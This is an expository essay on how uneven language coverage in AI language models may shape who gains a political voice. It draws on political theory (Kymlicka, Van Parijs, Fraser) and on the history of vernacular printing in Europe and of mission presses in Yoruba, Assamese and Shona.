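# Language coverage gaps in AI models and who gets a political voice

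## Political voice, languages and language models: the background

Language models are the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People use them to look things up, translate, draft letters and, increasingly, find out about public affairs. The models handle English best, a few dozen other languages well, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages badly or not at all. People take part in politics mostly by talking, reading and writing, so this gap may affect who gets heard.

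There are two competing predictions about how language models will affect speakers of small languages. One is that these speakers will be marginalised. As information, public services and debate move onto tools that work badly in their language, they will have to switch to a bigger language or drop out. The other is that the same tools will make it cheap to translate, transcribe and publish in small languages, so their speakers will build their own publics, meaning groups of people, mostly strangers, who discuss common affairs through shared media.

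In *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, the legal scholar Noa Mor (2025) argues that language models bring far-reaching benefits to languages that were already dominant and limited ones to a small segment of the rest, and so may widen old inequalities. But Mor also grants that speakers of some marginalised languages gain machine translation, generated text and access to digital services. Predictions of marginalisation and of wider access can therefore start from the same facts but differ over which effect will be larger, and for whom.

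### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to bring its predictions slightly closer to what the human author wrote. After a vast number of these adjustments, the program can write fluently and answer questions, because the facts, phrases and habits of argument in the training text have shaped those numbers. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it needs only raw, or "unlabelled", text. They usually then fine-tune the program on a smaller set of labelled data, such as questions that people have paired with good answers.

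A language with little text gives a language model little to learn from. Developers can partly make up for this through cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses what it learned in one language when working in another, but how much this helps varies a great deal.

Most of the raw text comes from the web, which represents the world's population poorly. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while the languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Tagalog, the main basis of the national language of the Philippines, has about 80 million speakers but little web text, partly because many Filipinos write in English at school and at work. Elsewhere, the obstacle is internet access. Mor notes that more than a third of the world's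 people have no internet connection.

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) open *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* with a riddle comparing two unnamed official languages. One has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles. The other has 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles, so the first has more than 200 times as many articles per speaker. The two catalogues of labelled datasets they searched contained 69 items for the first and two for the second.

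### Low-resource languages

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, speech or labelled data to train on, however many people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and adds that the data that do exist often represent the language and its speakers' lives poorly. Mor prefers "digitally marginalized languages", arguing that the neutral wording of "low-resource" hides the colonial and economic history that left some languages without data and makes the result look inevitable. The objection has force, but "low-resource" describes something developers can count, and it leaves open whether marginalisation follows.

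Joshi and colleagues compared 2,485 languages by their unlabelled text, measured in Wikipedia pages, and their labelled data, measured in catalogued datasets. They found six clusters, and these resource classes, numbered 0 to 5, have become a common way to describe how much data a language has.

| Class and nickname | Data in 2020 | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Warlpiri (Australia) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
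| 1, the Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, the Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, the Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, the Underdogs | Raw text near the top level, less labelled data | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, the Winners | Plenty of both | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

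The scale is rough. It counts each dataset as one item regardless of size, and it predates public chatbots. It also groups languages whose political situations have little in common, such as Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers, and Cherokee, both in class 1. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) instead sorted 6,420 languages by number of speakers and by vitality, which ranges from institutionally supported to extinct. A great many were either endangered with few speakers or stable with a small or middling number. For politics, these differences matter as much as data does, because even with better tools, a Bhojpuri speaker could reach tens of millions of people and a Warlpiri speaker only a few thousand.

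Joshi and colleagues also made an early version of the marginalisation prediction, suggesting that neglect by technology could draw speakers away from class 0 languages and towards class 5. This is only a plausible guess, because they measured datasets and conference papers and did not follow any speakers.

### Three tests of political voice

Political voice is the ability to learn about public matters, to be understood when speaking on them, and to influence what is decided, so it includes more than voting. Patten and Kymlicka (2003), in *Language Rights and Political Theory*, describe how theorists of democracy shifted their focus, from about 1990, from counting votes to the discussion that comes before voting. They quote the political theorist Simone Chambers: "voice, rather than votes, is the vehicle of empowerment". Small groups have the most to gain from this discussion. Gay and lesbian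 people, deaf people and indigenous peoples each make up less than 5 per cent of the electorate in the countries Patten and Kymlicka consider, and they advanced largely by changing what the majority thought fair.

Political voice can be split into three tests, the first two of which are being informed and being understood. Being informed means that people can find out, in a language they follow easily, who is standing for office, what a law says and how to register. Being understood means that their meaning gets across when they address an official, a fellow citizen or software that sorts what citizens send in. Patten and Kymlicka retell a case that did not involve computers. In a Norwegian municipality where 90 per cent of people spoke Sámi, an indigenous language, a class of pupils wrote to the local police in Sámi to ask permission to hold a bazaar. The police returned the letter with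 a note saying it should have been in Norwegian.

Forming a public requires more than either of these. Speakers must be able to argue with one another, including strangers, through shared media, and their conclusions must have some chance of reaching decision-makers. A chatbot that answered every election question correctly in Burmese would help greatly to inform people, but it would not by itself support discussion among Burmese speakers, because each exchange is private.

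In *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (2007) gives two conditions for public opinion to be legitimate. Everyone with a stake in the outcome must be able to take part (inclusiveness), and participants must have roughly equal chances to state their views, put issues on the agenda and get a fair hearing (parity). A language gap can break parity even when everyone is formally allowed to take part, as the Sámi pupils are allowed to write to the police.

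### Kymlicka: politics in the vernacular

In *Politics in the Vernacular*, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (2001) argues that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular", the language people speak daily. He reasons that most people feel at ease debating politics only in their own tongue, while elites learn other languages well and get constant practice in them. Arguing about politics also takes far more fluency than shopping or business does, and political speech is full of ritual phrases whose point a foreigner can miss even after translating them. So when debate moves into a second language, the people who keep taking part are those with practice in that language.

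His evidence is mostly European. Reformers in Belgium hoped that citizens would read a Flemish newspaper in the morning and watch the French news at night, but hardly anyone outside intellectual circles did. In his account, political debate in the European Union, which has no common press, remains limited to elites. He also argues from dignity that when a state does its business in the language of ordinary people, it confirms that the state belongs to them.

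Kymlicka's main cases are Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and Canada, rich countries whose minority languages have schools, broadcasters and a region of their own. His account of why people fall silent in a second language should hold just as well for Zulu or Bhojpuri speakers, but his remedy, a self-governing region with its own media, is much harder to copy in a country with hundreds of languages. Kymlicka also notes that states have often spread common languages by pressing minorities to give up their own. He and Patten concede that choosing one language for debate can itself exclude people.

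In a chapter they wrote together, Kymlicka and Christine Straehle set aside mass translation among citizens because it "can quickly become prohibitively expensive and cumbersome". That premise looks weaker now than in 2001, because language models have made translation cheaper.

### Van Parijs: a shared second language, with compensation

In *Europe's three language problems*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs considers how people with no common vernacular choose a language. In 2001 Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, spoke in English to hundreds of pupils from eleven language sections in a Brussels school canteen and told them that equality between official languages was a fundamental principle. According to Van Parijs, the room had no interpreting booths, so speakers chose the language that the least proficient listener knew best. He calls this the maximin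 rule. The more often it leads people to choose English, the more reason and opportunity others have to learn English, which makes it still more likely to be chosen.

He thinks this is good on balance. Without a common language, only people who can pay interpreters can organise across borders, and he wants associations of workers, sick people and poor people to be able to do so too. His example is a group of two British, two French and two German people. If each picks a second language at random, any three of them share a language 60 per cent of the time, and five or six never do. If the French and Germans learn English and the British learn nothing, any group of them can talk, and the total amount of language learning falls by a third.

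Van Parijs (2011), in *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World*, identifies three injustices in the privileged position of English: native speakers benefit from other people's learning without sharing the cost, their mother tongue gives them better opportunities, and other languages are denied equal respect. His article *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride* proposes that each group's share of the cost of learning should be proportional to its benefit, and considers taxing native speakers to subsidise everyone else's lessons.

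In *The linguistic territoriality principle*, Van Parijs (2010) worries less about the free ride and the unequal opportunities than he had earlier. He argues that non-Anglophones could take free English information, much of it on the web, as compensation, and that a ban on dubbing films would teach English cheaply. He thinks unequal respect is the hardest problem to repair. He proposes making each language "queen" in some territory, where it is the official language and newcomers have to learn it.

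Free English information, though, compensates only those who can read English. The territorial remedy requires a territory, and Van Parijs himself observes that communication on the web has none. A chatbot is in the same position, since it serves speakers of every language from the same servers.

Kymlicka and Van Parijs disagree on an empirical question, whether people with ordinary schooling can learn a second language well enough to argue about politics in it. Kymlicka thinks their competence will stay limited, while Van Parijs thinks it rises with use, as it has among young Europeans. But young Europeans have had good schools and years of English television, so it would be rash to predict a Burmese farmer's prospects from their progress.

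### Fraser: counterpublics that face outward

Kymlicka and Van Parijs both ask which language a common forum should use, while Fraser doubts that one forum is enough. *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (Fraser, 1990) starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's description of a public sphere in which private citizens discuss common affairs and hold the state to account, setting aside differences of rank and arguing as if they were equals. Fraser replies that setting inequality aside does not remove it, and that the dominant group's way of talking is treated as neutral. She cites research on mixed-sex meetings in which men interrupted women more than women interrupted men, and women's contributions more often went unanswered.

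Fraser also argues that if there is only one public, people in a weaker position have nowhere to work out what they need, and how to express it, without the stronger party looking on. They have often created such places for themselves, which Fraser calls "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookstores and conferences. The movement coined terms such as "sexism" and "sexual harassment", which strengthened women's position in official debate.

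Members of a counterpublic withdraw and regroup in it, and they also train there for campaigns aimed at everyone else. Fraser therefore insists that it is not an enclave, though others may force it to become one. Some counterpublics are openly anti-democratic, and even well-meaning ones exclude people in their own ways. Mor reports the same problem online, where stronger subgroups within a marginalised language community have sometimes written its content and left out women, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people.

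Fraser's 1990 essay is chiefly about gender and class. In 2007 she wrote about language directly, arguing that a public that uses a single language excludes some of the people its decisions affect, and that one that uses English favours global elites. Unlike the feminists, a language community that spans national borders may have no single government to address.

### What each would want from AI

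Only Mor's work is about chatbots, so we have to infer what the others imply for AI. By Kymlicka's argument, models should be good enough in a language for newspapers, schools, councils and voters to do all their political business in it. A chatbot with correct grammar but a stilted political vocabulary would fall short, because so much of political speech is ritual. Giving everyone an excellent English tutor would not meet this standard either.

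Van Parijs could more easily accept models that work better in some languages than in others. He would consider it a good outcome if AI made the common language cheap to learn for people who cannot afford lessons, those who profit from the dominance of English paid part of the cost, and every other language kept its official status in its home territory.

Fraser's argument makes it important to ask who runs the arena. Stanford HAI describes three ways of building models for low-resource languages: massively multilingual models covering 100 or more languages, mainly from large American firms; regional models for 10 to 20 languages, from universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South; and models for a single language. Regional and single-language models seem closer to what Fraser has in mind, if speakers have a real say in them. A service that replied in fluent Zulu with opinions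 taken from English websites would give Zulu speakers information but no forum of their own. Even an active Zulu forum would be the enclave she warns about if its discussions never reached the government.

Machine translation tests all of these arguments. Van Parijs, discussing Europe's language problems, considered software that would combine speech recognition with translation, and expected little from it. He thought people would have to speak stiffly to avoid being misunderstood, and that any group that talks regularly develops private jokes and borrowed words that a program would handle badly. His complaint about stiffness described the software of the early 2000s and no longer holds up well for languages in classes 4 and 5. If translation became that good in every class, his main reason for wanting a common language would weaken, and so would Kymlicka's worry about expense. Fraser's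 concern would remain, because people whose every word was immediately translated into the majority's language would still need somewhere to talk among themselves first.

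## Which languages were printed in Europe, 1450 to 1900, and who gained

Printing spread through Europe from the 1450s and made text much cheaper. It had both of the effects that people now predict from language models. Some vernaculars became languages of scholarship, news and government, while others stayed in daily use at home but lost, or never gained, a place in public life.

Before print, most of western Europe used one language for writing, law and worship and another for everyday speech, a situation linguists call diglossia. The written language was Latin, which only 1 or 2 per cent of people could read. *Language, Knowledge, and Growth* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2021) cites an estimate of 40 to 70 spoken vernaculars in early modern Europe. More people could read a vernacular than Latin, because merchants and craftsmen needed written records. A survey of Florence in 1480 listed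 1,031 boys at school, of whom 75 were learning Latin and 553 were learning to read, write or calculate in the vernacular.

### Anderson's print capitalism

The best-known account of what print did to these languages is by the political scientist Benedict Anderson, in *The Origins of National Consciousness*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Imagined Communities*. He starts from the printers' need for customers. Printers had produced at least 20 million books by 1500 and perhaps 200 million by 1600. Their first customers were readers of Latin, who lived all over Europe but were few in any one place. Anderson thinks printers took about 150 years to saturate this market. Nearly everyone else knew only one language, so printers who wanted to sell more books had to sell them in the vernaculars.

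Three other developments also favored vernacular languages over Latin. Scholars revived the elaborate Latin of ancient Rome, which took the language further from ordinary life. Kings and their officials, for their own convenience, began to do business in a vernacular, as the English courts did after 1362 and the French courts from 1539. The Reformation, the revolt against the Catholic Church that Martin Luther began in 1517, created a mass readership. Luther's works made up at least a third of all German-language books sold between 1518 and 1525. Cheap Protestant editions reached merchants and women, who typically knew little or no Latin, and drew them into religious and political conflict. Francis I of France was so alarmed that he banned all printing in 1535, but he could not enforce the ban because Protestant presses just across his eastern border supplied smugglers.

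Each local dialect had too few buyers to support a printer, so printers merged related dialects into a much smaller number of print languages, which Anderson places "below Latin and above the spoken vernaculars". People who could barely understand each other in conversation could now read the same page. They gradually became aware that hundreds of thousands of others read the same language, and that people outside this group did not. Anderson calls a nation an imagined community because its members picture themselves as belonging together although most of them will never meet.

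Print also slowed the rate at which languages changed, so people today can still read seventeenth-century books and think of their nation as old. It raised the status of the dialects closest to the print language, which shaped its final form, while other dialects "lost caste". Anderson stresses that nobody planned this at first. Governments later imitated this process deliberately. Atatürk, for example, made Turkey adopt the Latin alphabet, which cut Turkish readers off from other Turkic-speaking peoples with whom they had shared the Arabic script.

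### Objections to Anderson

Historians cite Anderson constantly but rarely accept the whole argument. In the symposium *Benedict Anderson's Imagined Communities*, the historian Breuilly (2016) reports that many of them describe imagined communities in societies without print, which would mean that such communities did not need print. Anderson thought nationalism began in the American colonies, but specialists on Spanish America, who have examined that case most closely, have mostly rejected his account of it. One traces national feeling there to the sixteenth century, and others find little of it before independence.

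Balakrishnan (2016), in *The National Imagination*, first published in 1995, points out that language borders and state borders seldom match. Several nations may share a language, and in some states the official language is nobody's mother tongue. Anderson had already conceded much of this, and used the history of the Americas to explain it. Balakrishnan's deeper objection is that sharing newspapers cannot explain why people die for their country, which he thinks war and the state explain better. This weakens Anderson's theory of nationalism more than his account of how a reading public forms, since members of a public must read and argue with one another but need not be willing to fight for it.

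Anderson also says little about why some vernaculars became established and others did not. In *Publishing Nations*, the political scientist Sasaki (2017) tested the link between presses and standard languages in 171 European ethnic groups from 1400 to 2000. He chose a homeland city for each group, recorded when that city first had a press, and treated a language as standardised once it had a comprehensive monolingual dictionary. Among the 96 groups with a recorded press, 86 per cent had such a dictionary by 2000, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. After allowing for universities, bishops, war, terrain, religion and imperial rule, Sasaki still found that a press roughly quadrupled a group's chance of standardising its language.

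Dictionaries, however, came an average of 363 years after the press, and only 26 groups had one before the twentieth century. A press made a standard variety possible, but somebody still had to pay scholars to write the dictionary and then get people to use it. Sasaki's list contains only groups that still exist. It leaves out peoples who gave up both their language and their separate identity, so it probably understates how many groups lost out.

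### What changed when printers left Latin

Binzel and colleagues measured the shift to the vernaculars in the 2023 revision of their paper. They used the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of all known books and pamphlets from the first two centuries of European printing, which lists more than 350,000 titles for 1451 to 1600. A work counts again whenever a printer reissued it in another city or another year. Because transport was expensive and printers usually reprinted a book locally, the count is a fair guide to what people in a city could buy. It does not include the number of copies printed.

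The vernacular share of titles rose from about 30 per cent in 1500 to almost 60 per cent in 1600, with a sharp increase after 1517. To find out whether this was more than a general boom in printing, Binzel and colleagues compared how the numbers of Latin and vernacular titles changed in each of 323 cities, decade by decade, from 1478 to 1577. Anything that affected all printing in a city, such as a new press, should change both counts and so cancel out. The two counts moved in parallel before 1517. Vernacular titles rose by 25 per cent relative to Latin ones in the first decade after 1517, and the relative rise was over 50 per cent by the last two decades of the period, although Latin printing did not shrink. The change began in the Holy Roman Empire, the German-centred federation where Luther lived, and reached cities elsewhere within about a decade.

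Readers also got more variety. Relative to Latin, the number of authors available in the vernacular in a typical city rose by 22 per cent in the first decade after 1517 and by 30 per cent in the second. At first, printers were reissuing existing authors in more cities, as the total number of authors in Europe did not rise. The average number of subjects covered by vernacular books rose by 7 per cent relative to Latin in the first decade and by 18 per cent in the last two. Kinds of book that had barely existed in print, such as works on agriculture and economics, military handbooks and news books, became more common, mostly in the vernaculars.

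Who got to write bears more directly on political voice. Binzel and colleagues looked up the family background of the 468 authors, excluding Luther, who had at least 50 works in the catalogue, and found it for 246. They classed an author's background as high if the family was noble, the author was literate in Latin, the parents had been to university or the father was a churchman. Everyone else, including the children of farmers and craftsmen, counted as low. Low-background authors wrote 15 per cent of the group's vernacular works before the Reformation and 53 per cent afterwards. But their share of Latin works also rose, from 16 to 42 per cent, so the shift to the vernacular can explain only part of their gain.

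The Reformation changed schools, churches and city governments as well as books, and any of those changes might have produced the same results. Binzel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without Protestant cities, and then also without Catholic cities within 100 kilometres of a Protestant one. In the remaining 160 cities, the pattern was similar but slower to appear, with authors from a low background gaining ground only after 40 or 50 years.

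### Distance from Latin, and city growth

The economists also asked whether vernacular printing made cities grow. A simple comparison could mislead, because a rich merchant class might both buy more vernacular books and attract more people to the city. The usual solution is an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. They used the linguistic distance between a city's vernacular and Latin, because a vernacular close to Latin could easily borrow its words and grammar, which made the vernacular easier to standardise and print. They measured this distance by comparing how often eight types of consonant occurred in each city's vernacular titles and in Latin titles.

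Before 1517, vernacular printing outside the Holy Roman Empire followed the same trend in cities whose speech was closer to Latin, the established language of print, as in other cities. By 1568 to 1577, it had grown by about 40 per cent more in the cities whose speech was closer to Latin.

Binzel and colleagues used distance from Latin to predict how many vernacular titles were printed between 1518 and 1600 in the 232 cities with population figures. They then used these predictions to explain population growth in the following century. An increase of one standard deviation in vernacular output, roughly the difference between Bamberg (100 titles) and Valencia (905), was associated with 17 per cent higher city growth. Cities with more vernacular titles also produced more people who later became famous.

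The 17 per cent estimate is causal only if distance from Latin affected growth solely through vernacular printing. This is a strong assumption, since the cities closest to Latin were mostly in Italy and Spain, which differed from northern Europe in much besides language. Binzel and colleagues therefore compare cities within the same country and control for location, trade routes, universities, bishops and religion. They also ran the analysis on growth in the fifteenth century, when vernacular printing had hardly begun and distance from Latin should have had no effect. The estimate was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one. The measure of distance also comes partly from titles printed after 1517, so a city whose printers had already borrowed many Latin words would look closer to Latin for that reason. The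 evidence that print became more varied in language, authors and subjects is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the growth estimate.

Titles, authors, subjects, population and famous births show what people could read and how cities prospered, but they do not measure political participation. The catalogue's subject headings suggest that much political print consisted of authorities telling people what to do. Across all languages, the catalogue lists 23,351 ordinances and edicts and 7,494 political tracts. Vernacular print clearly helped people to be informed and let more of them write, which are two of the three tests of political voice. The third, whether ordinary readers had more influence on rulers' decisions, has to be judged from other evidence.

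### The dialects and languages that lost

The gains went to very few languages. Binzel and colleagues give the number of titles in each language for 1451 to 1600:

| Language | Titles |
|---|---|
| Latin | 165,943 |
| German | 52,071 |
| French | 46,514 |
| Italian | 39,769 |
| Dutch | 12,001 |
| English | 11,612 |
| Spanish | 10,865 |
| Czech | 1,886 |
| Polish | 1,019 |
| Portuguese | 848 |
| Danish | 824 |
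| Catalan | 756 |
| Hungarian | 493 |
| Swedish | 393 |

Six languages account for more than 96 per cent of the vernacular titles. The catalogue has no entry for Breton, Welsh or Irish, although printers had issued books in all three by 1600. It also sorts titles by today's national languages, so every German dialect counts as German. A rise in "German" printing could therefore have been a loss for people who spoke a different dialect from the one being printed.

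Speakers of Low German, the language of the northern plain, were in that position. Theirs had been the written language of the Hanseatic League, the association of trading towns around the Baltic and the North Sea. Northerners found Luther's German hard enough that his Bible had to be translated for them, but the High German standard still replaced Low German in writing. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of their work, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran reported that among German-speaking Protestant cities, those with a dialect like that of Wittenberg, where Luther lived, had larger increases in vernacular printing. Anderson explains the decline of Low German by its similarity to the winner. A northerner could learn to read High German and treat his own speech as a substandard form of it, whereas Czech was too different for its speakers to do the same. Being close to Latin helped a vernacular,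 and being close to a stronger vernacular could finish it off as a written language. (Missionaries in Africa and India later picked one dialect over its neighbours deliberately.)

Occitan, the language of southern France, was a separate language from French, and troubadours had written celebrated poetry in it since about 1100. It lost ground in print because southern officials, lawyers and writers took up French as the language of the king's courts, not because printers merged it into French. Printers sold French books to the people who could afford them, while villagers went on speaking Occitan for centuries with little to read in it.

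In January 1790, early in the French Revolution, the National Assembly decided to have its decrees published in regional languages, but the work was slow and expensive. The government later tried to eliminate those languages. In June 1794 Henri Grégoire, a priest and member of the revolutionary parliament, presented a report on the need to "annihilate" the patois, the dismissive French word for regional speech, and make the use of French universal. From replies to a questionnaire he had sent around the country in 1790, he estimated that at least six million people, mostly in the countryside, knew no French, that about as many could not hold a proper conversation in it, and that no more than three million spoke it well. France then had about 28 million people.

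Grégoire argued for a single language on democratic grounds. Every citizen was now eligible for public office. He warned that officials who could not write French would draft laws and documents badly, but that excluding them would create a new aristocracy of French speakers. He wanted a single language to give ordinary people a political voice. Van Parijs also argues for a common language, but he would protect the regional languages, which Grégoire wanted to eliminate.

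In July 1794 the French parliament required all public documents to be in French, but it suspended the law within weeks. The policy took hold only about 90 years later, when France made primary schooling free and compulsory. Sasaki retells the historian Eugen Weber's account of country schools in which a pupil caught speaking patois had to hold a token of shame until another pupil was caught. French schools excluded Breton from 1880 to 1951. Breton had been in print since 1499, when a dictionary in Breton, French and Latin appeared, and writers continued to use it in poetry, novels and journals. Its first monolingual dictionary came out only in 1958. Early printing helped Breton survive as a written language but did not get it into schools.

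### Welsh and Irish

In the sixteenth century the English crown ruled Wales and Ireland, though its hold on much of Ireland was weak until the end of the century. It governed in English, but most people in both countries spoke a Celtic language. In *Print and the Celtic Languages*, the historian Ó Ciosáin (2024) stresses that Irish, Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Breton followed contrasting paths of maintenance and decline between 1700 and 1900, although none had official recognition.

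William Morgan, a country vicar, published a complete Welsh Bible in 1588. Parliament had ordered the translation in 1563, along with services in Welsh wherever people commonly spoke it, because it wanted Wales to be Protestant and could not convert people in a language they did not understand. A law passed a generation earlier still excluded Welsh speakers from public office. But after 1588, congregations all over Wales heard the same formal Welsh every Sunday, and in the eighteenth century travelling schools taught large numbers of adults and children to read it.

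Irish was in print almost as early. According to Trinity Today (2022), the magazine of Trinity College Dublin, reformers in Dublin published a religious poem and a catechism in Irish in 1571. Queen Elizabeth had hoped her Irish type would be used for the New Testament, but the translators began in earnest only after Trinity was founded in 1592. The New Testament appeared in 1602, and the Old Testament not until 1685. By then the Protestant church in Ireland was the church of conquerors and settlers, and most Irish speakers had stayed Catholic and had little reason to want its Bible. In Wales, by contrast, much of the clergy spoke the people's language.

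Irish Catholics printed a small number of their own books abroad. History Ireland's *Printing in the vernacular* describes the output of the Irish Franciscans at Louvain, in today's Belgium, as meagre. One friar translated a popular devotional work into Irish in 1650, apparently hoping to publish it there. Around 1710, another Franciscan was still copying the text by hand.

Printers in Ireland produced very few books in Irish in the eighteenth century, probably because they received few orders for them. Irish had no established church using it every week and no network of schools teaching people to read it, and Irish speakers who learned to read mostly did so in English. Scholars have often blamed the printers, who worked in largely English-speaking towns and supposedly lacked the language skills. But Ó Ciosáin points out in *The language of the printing-house* that printers in Ireland produced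 many books in Welsh and Scottish Gaelic in the same century, and they probably knew Welsh no better than Irish.

Print alone does not explain why the two languages fared so differently. Both had access to presses, and *Clóliosta*, a catalogue from the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies, covers printing in Irish from 1571 to 1871. Having a Bible in the language does not seem to be a complete explanation either. Sasaki found that groups with a vernacular Bible were about 1.6 times as likely to standardise their language, after allowing for the press, which had a much larger effect. The value of a Bible depended on whether a church that people trusted put it into daily use. The Great Famine of the 1840s then killed or drove abroad a disproportionate number of Irish speakers.

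The political consequences showed in the same decade. In 1847 government commissioners who knew no Welsh published a report on schools in Wales that blamed the Welsh language for the people's ignorance and poor morals. Welsh-language newspapers and magazines attacked it for years, writing for readers they already had. This was a counterpublic in Fraser's sense, though it had to use English to reach the government. Irish had no lasting periodical until the 1880s. Yet Ireland had produced one of the largest mass movements in Europe, led by Daniel O'Connell, who won Catholics the right to sit in Parliament in 1829. O'Connell was a native Irish speaker but campaigned mainly in English, and in 1833 he said English was so useful that he could watch the decline of Irish "without a sigh". Many Irish people gained a political voice by switching to English, while those who knew only Irish had to rely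 on neighbours to tell them what the speeches and newspapers said.

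## Mission presses and vernacular newspapers in Africa and India, 1800 to 2000

European printers had chosen which dialects to print largely by what would sell, but in much of Africa and India, Protestant missionaries made that choice in the nineteenth century. They wanted converts to read the Bible in their own language, so they devised spellings for languages that had none and shipped in presses. No mission society could pay for a Bible in every local form of speech, so missionaries had to decide which forms belonged to one language and whose version would represent it.

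In the 1830s British officials made Bengali the language of courts and schools in Assam, in north-eastern India. Many of them considered Assamese a dialect of Bengali. American Baptist missionaries disagreed, and in 1846 they launched *Orunodoi*, a magazine in Assamese. They and educated Assamese pressed the government until it restored Assamese to courts and schools in 1873. But the missionaries wrote in the speech of upper Assam, where they had their press, so people from the west of the province had to learn an eastern form at school.

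Printing presses were scarce and hard to use. In Africa, one cost about 25 years of a worker's wages, according to *The Long-Term Effects of the Printing Press in sub-Saharan Africa* (Cagé and Rueda, 2016). Methodist missionaries at Grahamstown in South Africa received an iron press in 1830, but its type lacked some characters needed for Xhosa, and they could not use the press for almost three years. Colonial governments kept their own presses for official papers, so an African who wanted to print something had to go to a mission.

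### Crowther's Yoruba Bible

Samuel Ajayi Crowther, unlike most Bible translators in Africa, translated into his own language, Yoruba. Slave raiders captured him in 1821, when he was about thirteen, in what is now south-western Nigeria. A British naval patrol intercepted the ship carrying him and took him to Sierra Leone, where the Anglican Church Missionary Society educated him. He published a Yoruba vocabulary in 1843 and three years later helped to found a mission at Abeokuta, in Yoruba country. In 1864 he became the first African bishop in the Anglican church. He and several colleagues, many of them also freed slaves, worked on the Yoruba Bible for more than thirty years and completed it in 1884.

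When he began, hardly anyone in the region would have called themselves Yoruba. The name belonged to the people of one kingdom, Oyo. Their neighbours were Egba, Ijebu, Ijesha or Ekiti, and after the Oyo empire collapsed in the 1830s these groups fought one another for much of the century. But in Sierra Leone, freed captives from all these groups lived side by side and found that they could understand each other. Missionaries extended the name Yoruba to all of them.

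Crowther's written Yoruba combined two neighbouring dialects. Its grammar followed the speech of Oyo, which he had grown up with, and its spelling mostly followed the sounds of Abeokuta, where he worked. He collected proverbs and idioms so that the text would not read like translated English.

Peel (2003), in *Religious Encounter and the Making of the Yoruba*, contends that the Yoruba came to see themselves as a distinct people through their encounter with the missions in the mid-nineteenth century. His main source is the journals that African mission workers wrote for the Church Missionary Society. He credits these workers, the first generation of literate Yoruba, more than the Europeans with shaping the new identity. His case is persuasive, although the journal writers had the most reason to believe in a single Yoruba nation, and most of their neighbours were neither Christian nor literate.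 The idea did spread to people who never joined the church. In the 1940s politicians founded a Yoruba cultural association, which grew into the party that governed western Nigeria in the 1950s.

Africans had less control over the mission's newspaper, *Iwe Irohin*. The English missionary Henry Townsend founded it at Abeokuta in 1859, and it printed news in Yoruba and later in English too. Townsend, who had opposed making Crowther a bishop, also used the paper to take sides in local politics. In 1867 the Egba expelled the European missionaries, a crowd wrecked the press, and the paper closed.

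### Doke's plan for a single Shona

By 1900, seven denominations had networks of mission stations in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Each wrote down the speech around its headquarters, using its own spelling. The Africans living there identified themselves by clan, totem and chiefdom, and had no common name. Chimhundu (1992), in *Early Missionaries and the Ethnolinguistic Factor During the ‘Invention of Tribalism’*, argues that the missions' rivalry turned Zezuru, Karanga and Manyika into the main dialect groups and left their speakers with regional identities that politicians could later set against each other.

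The missionaries knew they were dealing with one language. They discussed a common spelling at their conferences from 1903 to 1928, but the delegates defended their own regions and every meeting ended in deadlock. They also had financial reasons to agree, because Bible societies did not want to pay for several translations and the government would subsidise schoolbooks only if there was a single version. In 1928 the missionaries gave up and asked the government to find an expert.

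The government appointed Clement Doke, a linguist from Johannesburg, who began work in January 1929 with a committee of three missionaries representing the dialects. No African was a member. His 1931 recommendations, reprinted as Doke (2005), *Report on The Unification of The Shona Dialects*, gave the language its official name and treated its dialects very differently:

| Dialect group | Main area | Place in Doke's plan |
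|---|---|---|
| Zezuru | Centre, around the capital | Basis of the spelling and, with Karanga, of the grammar |
| Karanga | South | Joint basis of the grammar |
| Manyika | East | Words accepted, distinctive grammar left out |
| Ndau | South-east | Words accepted, distinctive grammar left out |
| Korekore | North and north-east | Words admitted sparingly |
| Kalanga | South-west | Separate spelling, no official status |

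Doke preferred Zezuru for practical reasons. It had all the sounds the common spelling needed, varied little from place to place and was spoken in the middle of the country. His treatment of Korekore is harder to defend. No denomination had its headquarters in the Korekore area, so nobody on the committee represented it. In an introduction to the reprint, the Zimbabwean linguist Herbert Chimhundu also calls Doke's decisions on Karanga and Ndau spellings inconsistent and attributes this to lobbying within the committee.

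Doke added eight special letters to the alphabet so that each sound would have its own symbol. The government immediately rejected two of them, and critics complained that the rest made printing and typing expensive. In 1955 a new committee returned to the ordinary Roman alphabet, so *bara* could mean either "give birth" or "write". A 1967 revision removed the ambiguity by spelling the word for "write" *bhara*. Settled spelling made dictionaries, school examinations and a large published literature possible, and much later it mattered for the benchmarks researchers use to test language models.

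Written Shona is harder for some speakers than for others. A Karanga speaker says *fuma* for "wealth" but must write *pfuma*, and a Manyika speaker says *wana* for "children" but must write *vana*. Zezuru speakers face few such difficulties. Chimhundu's introduction concludes that written Shona is more of a special language for the Manyika than for others.

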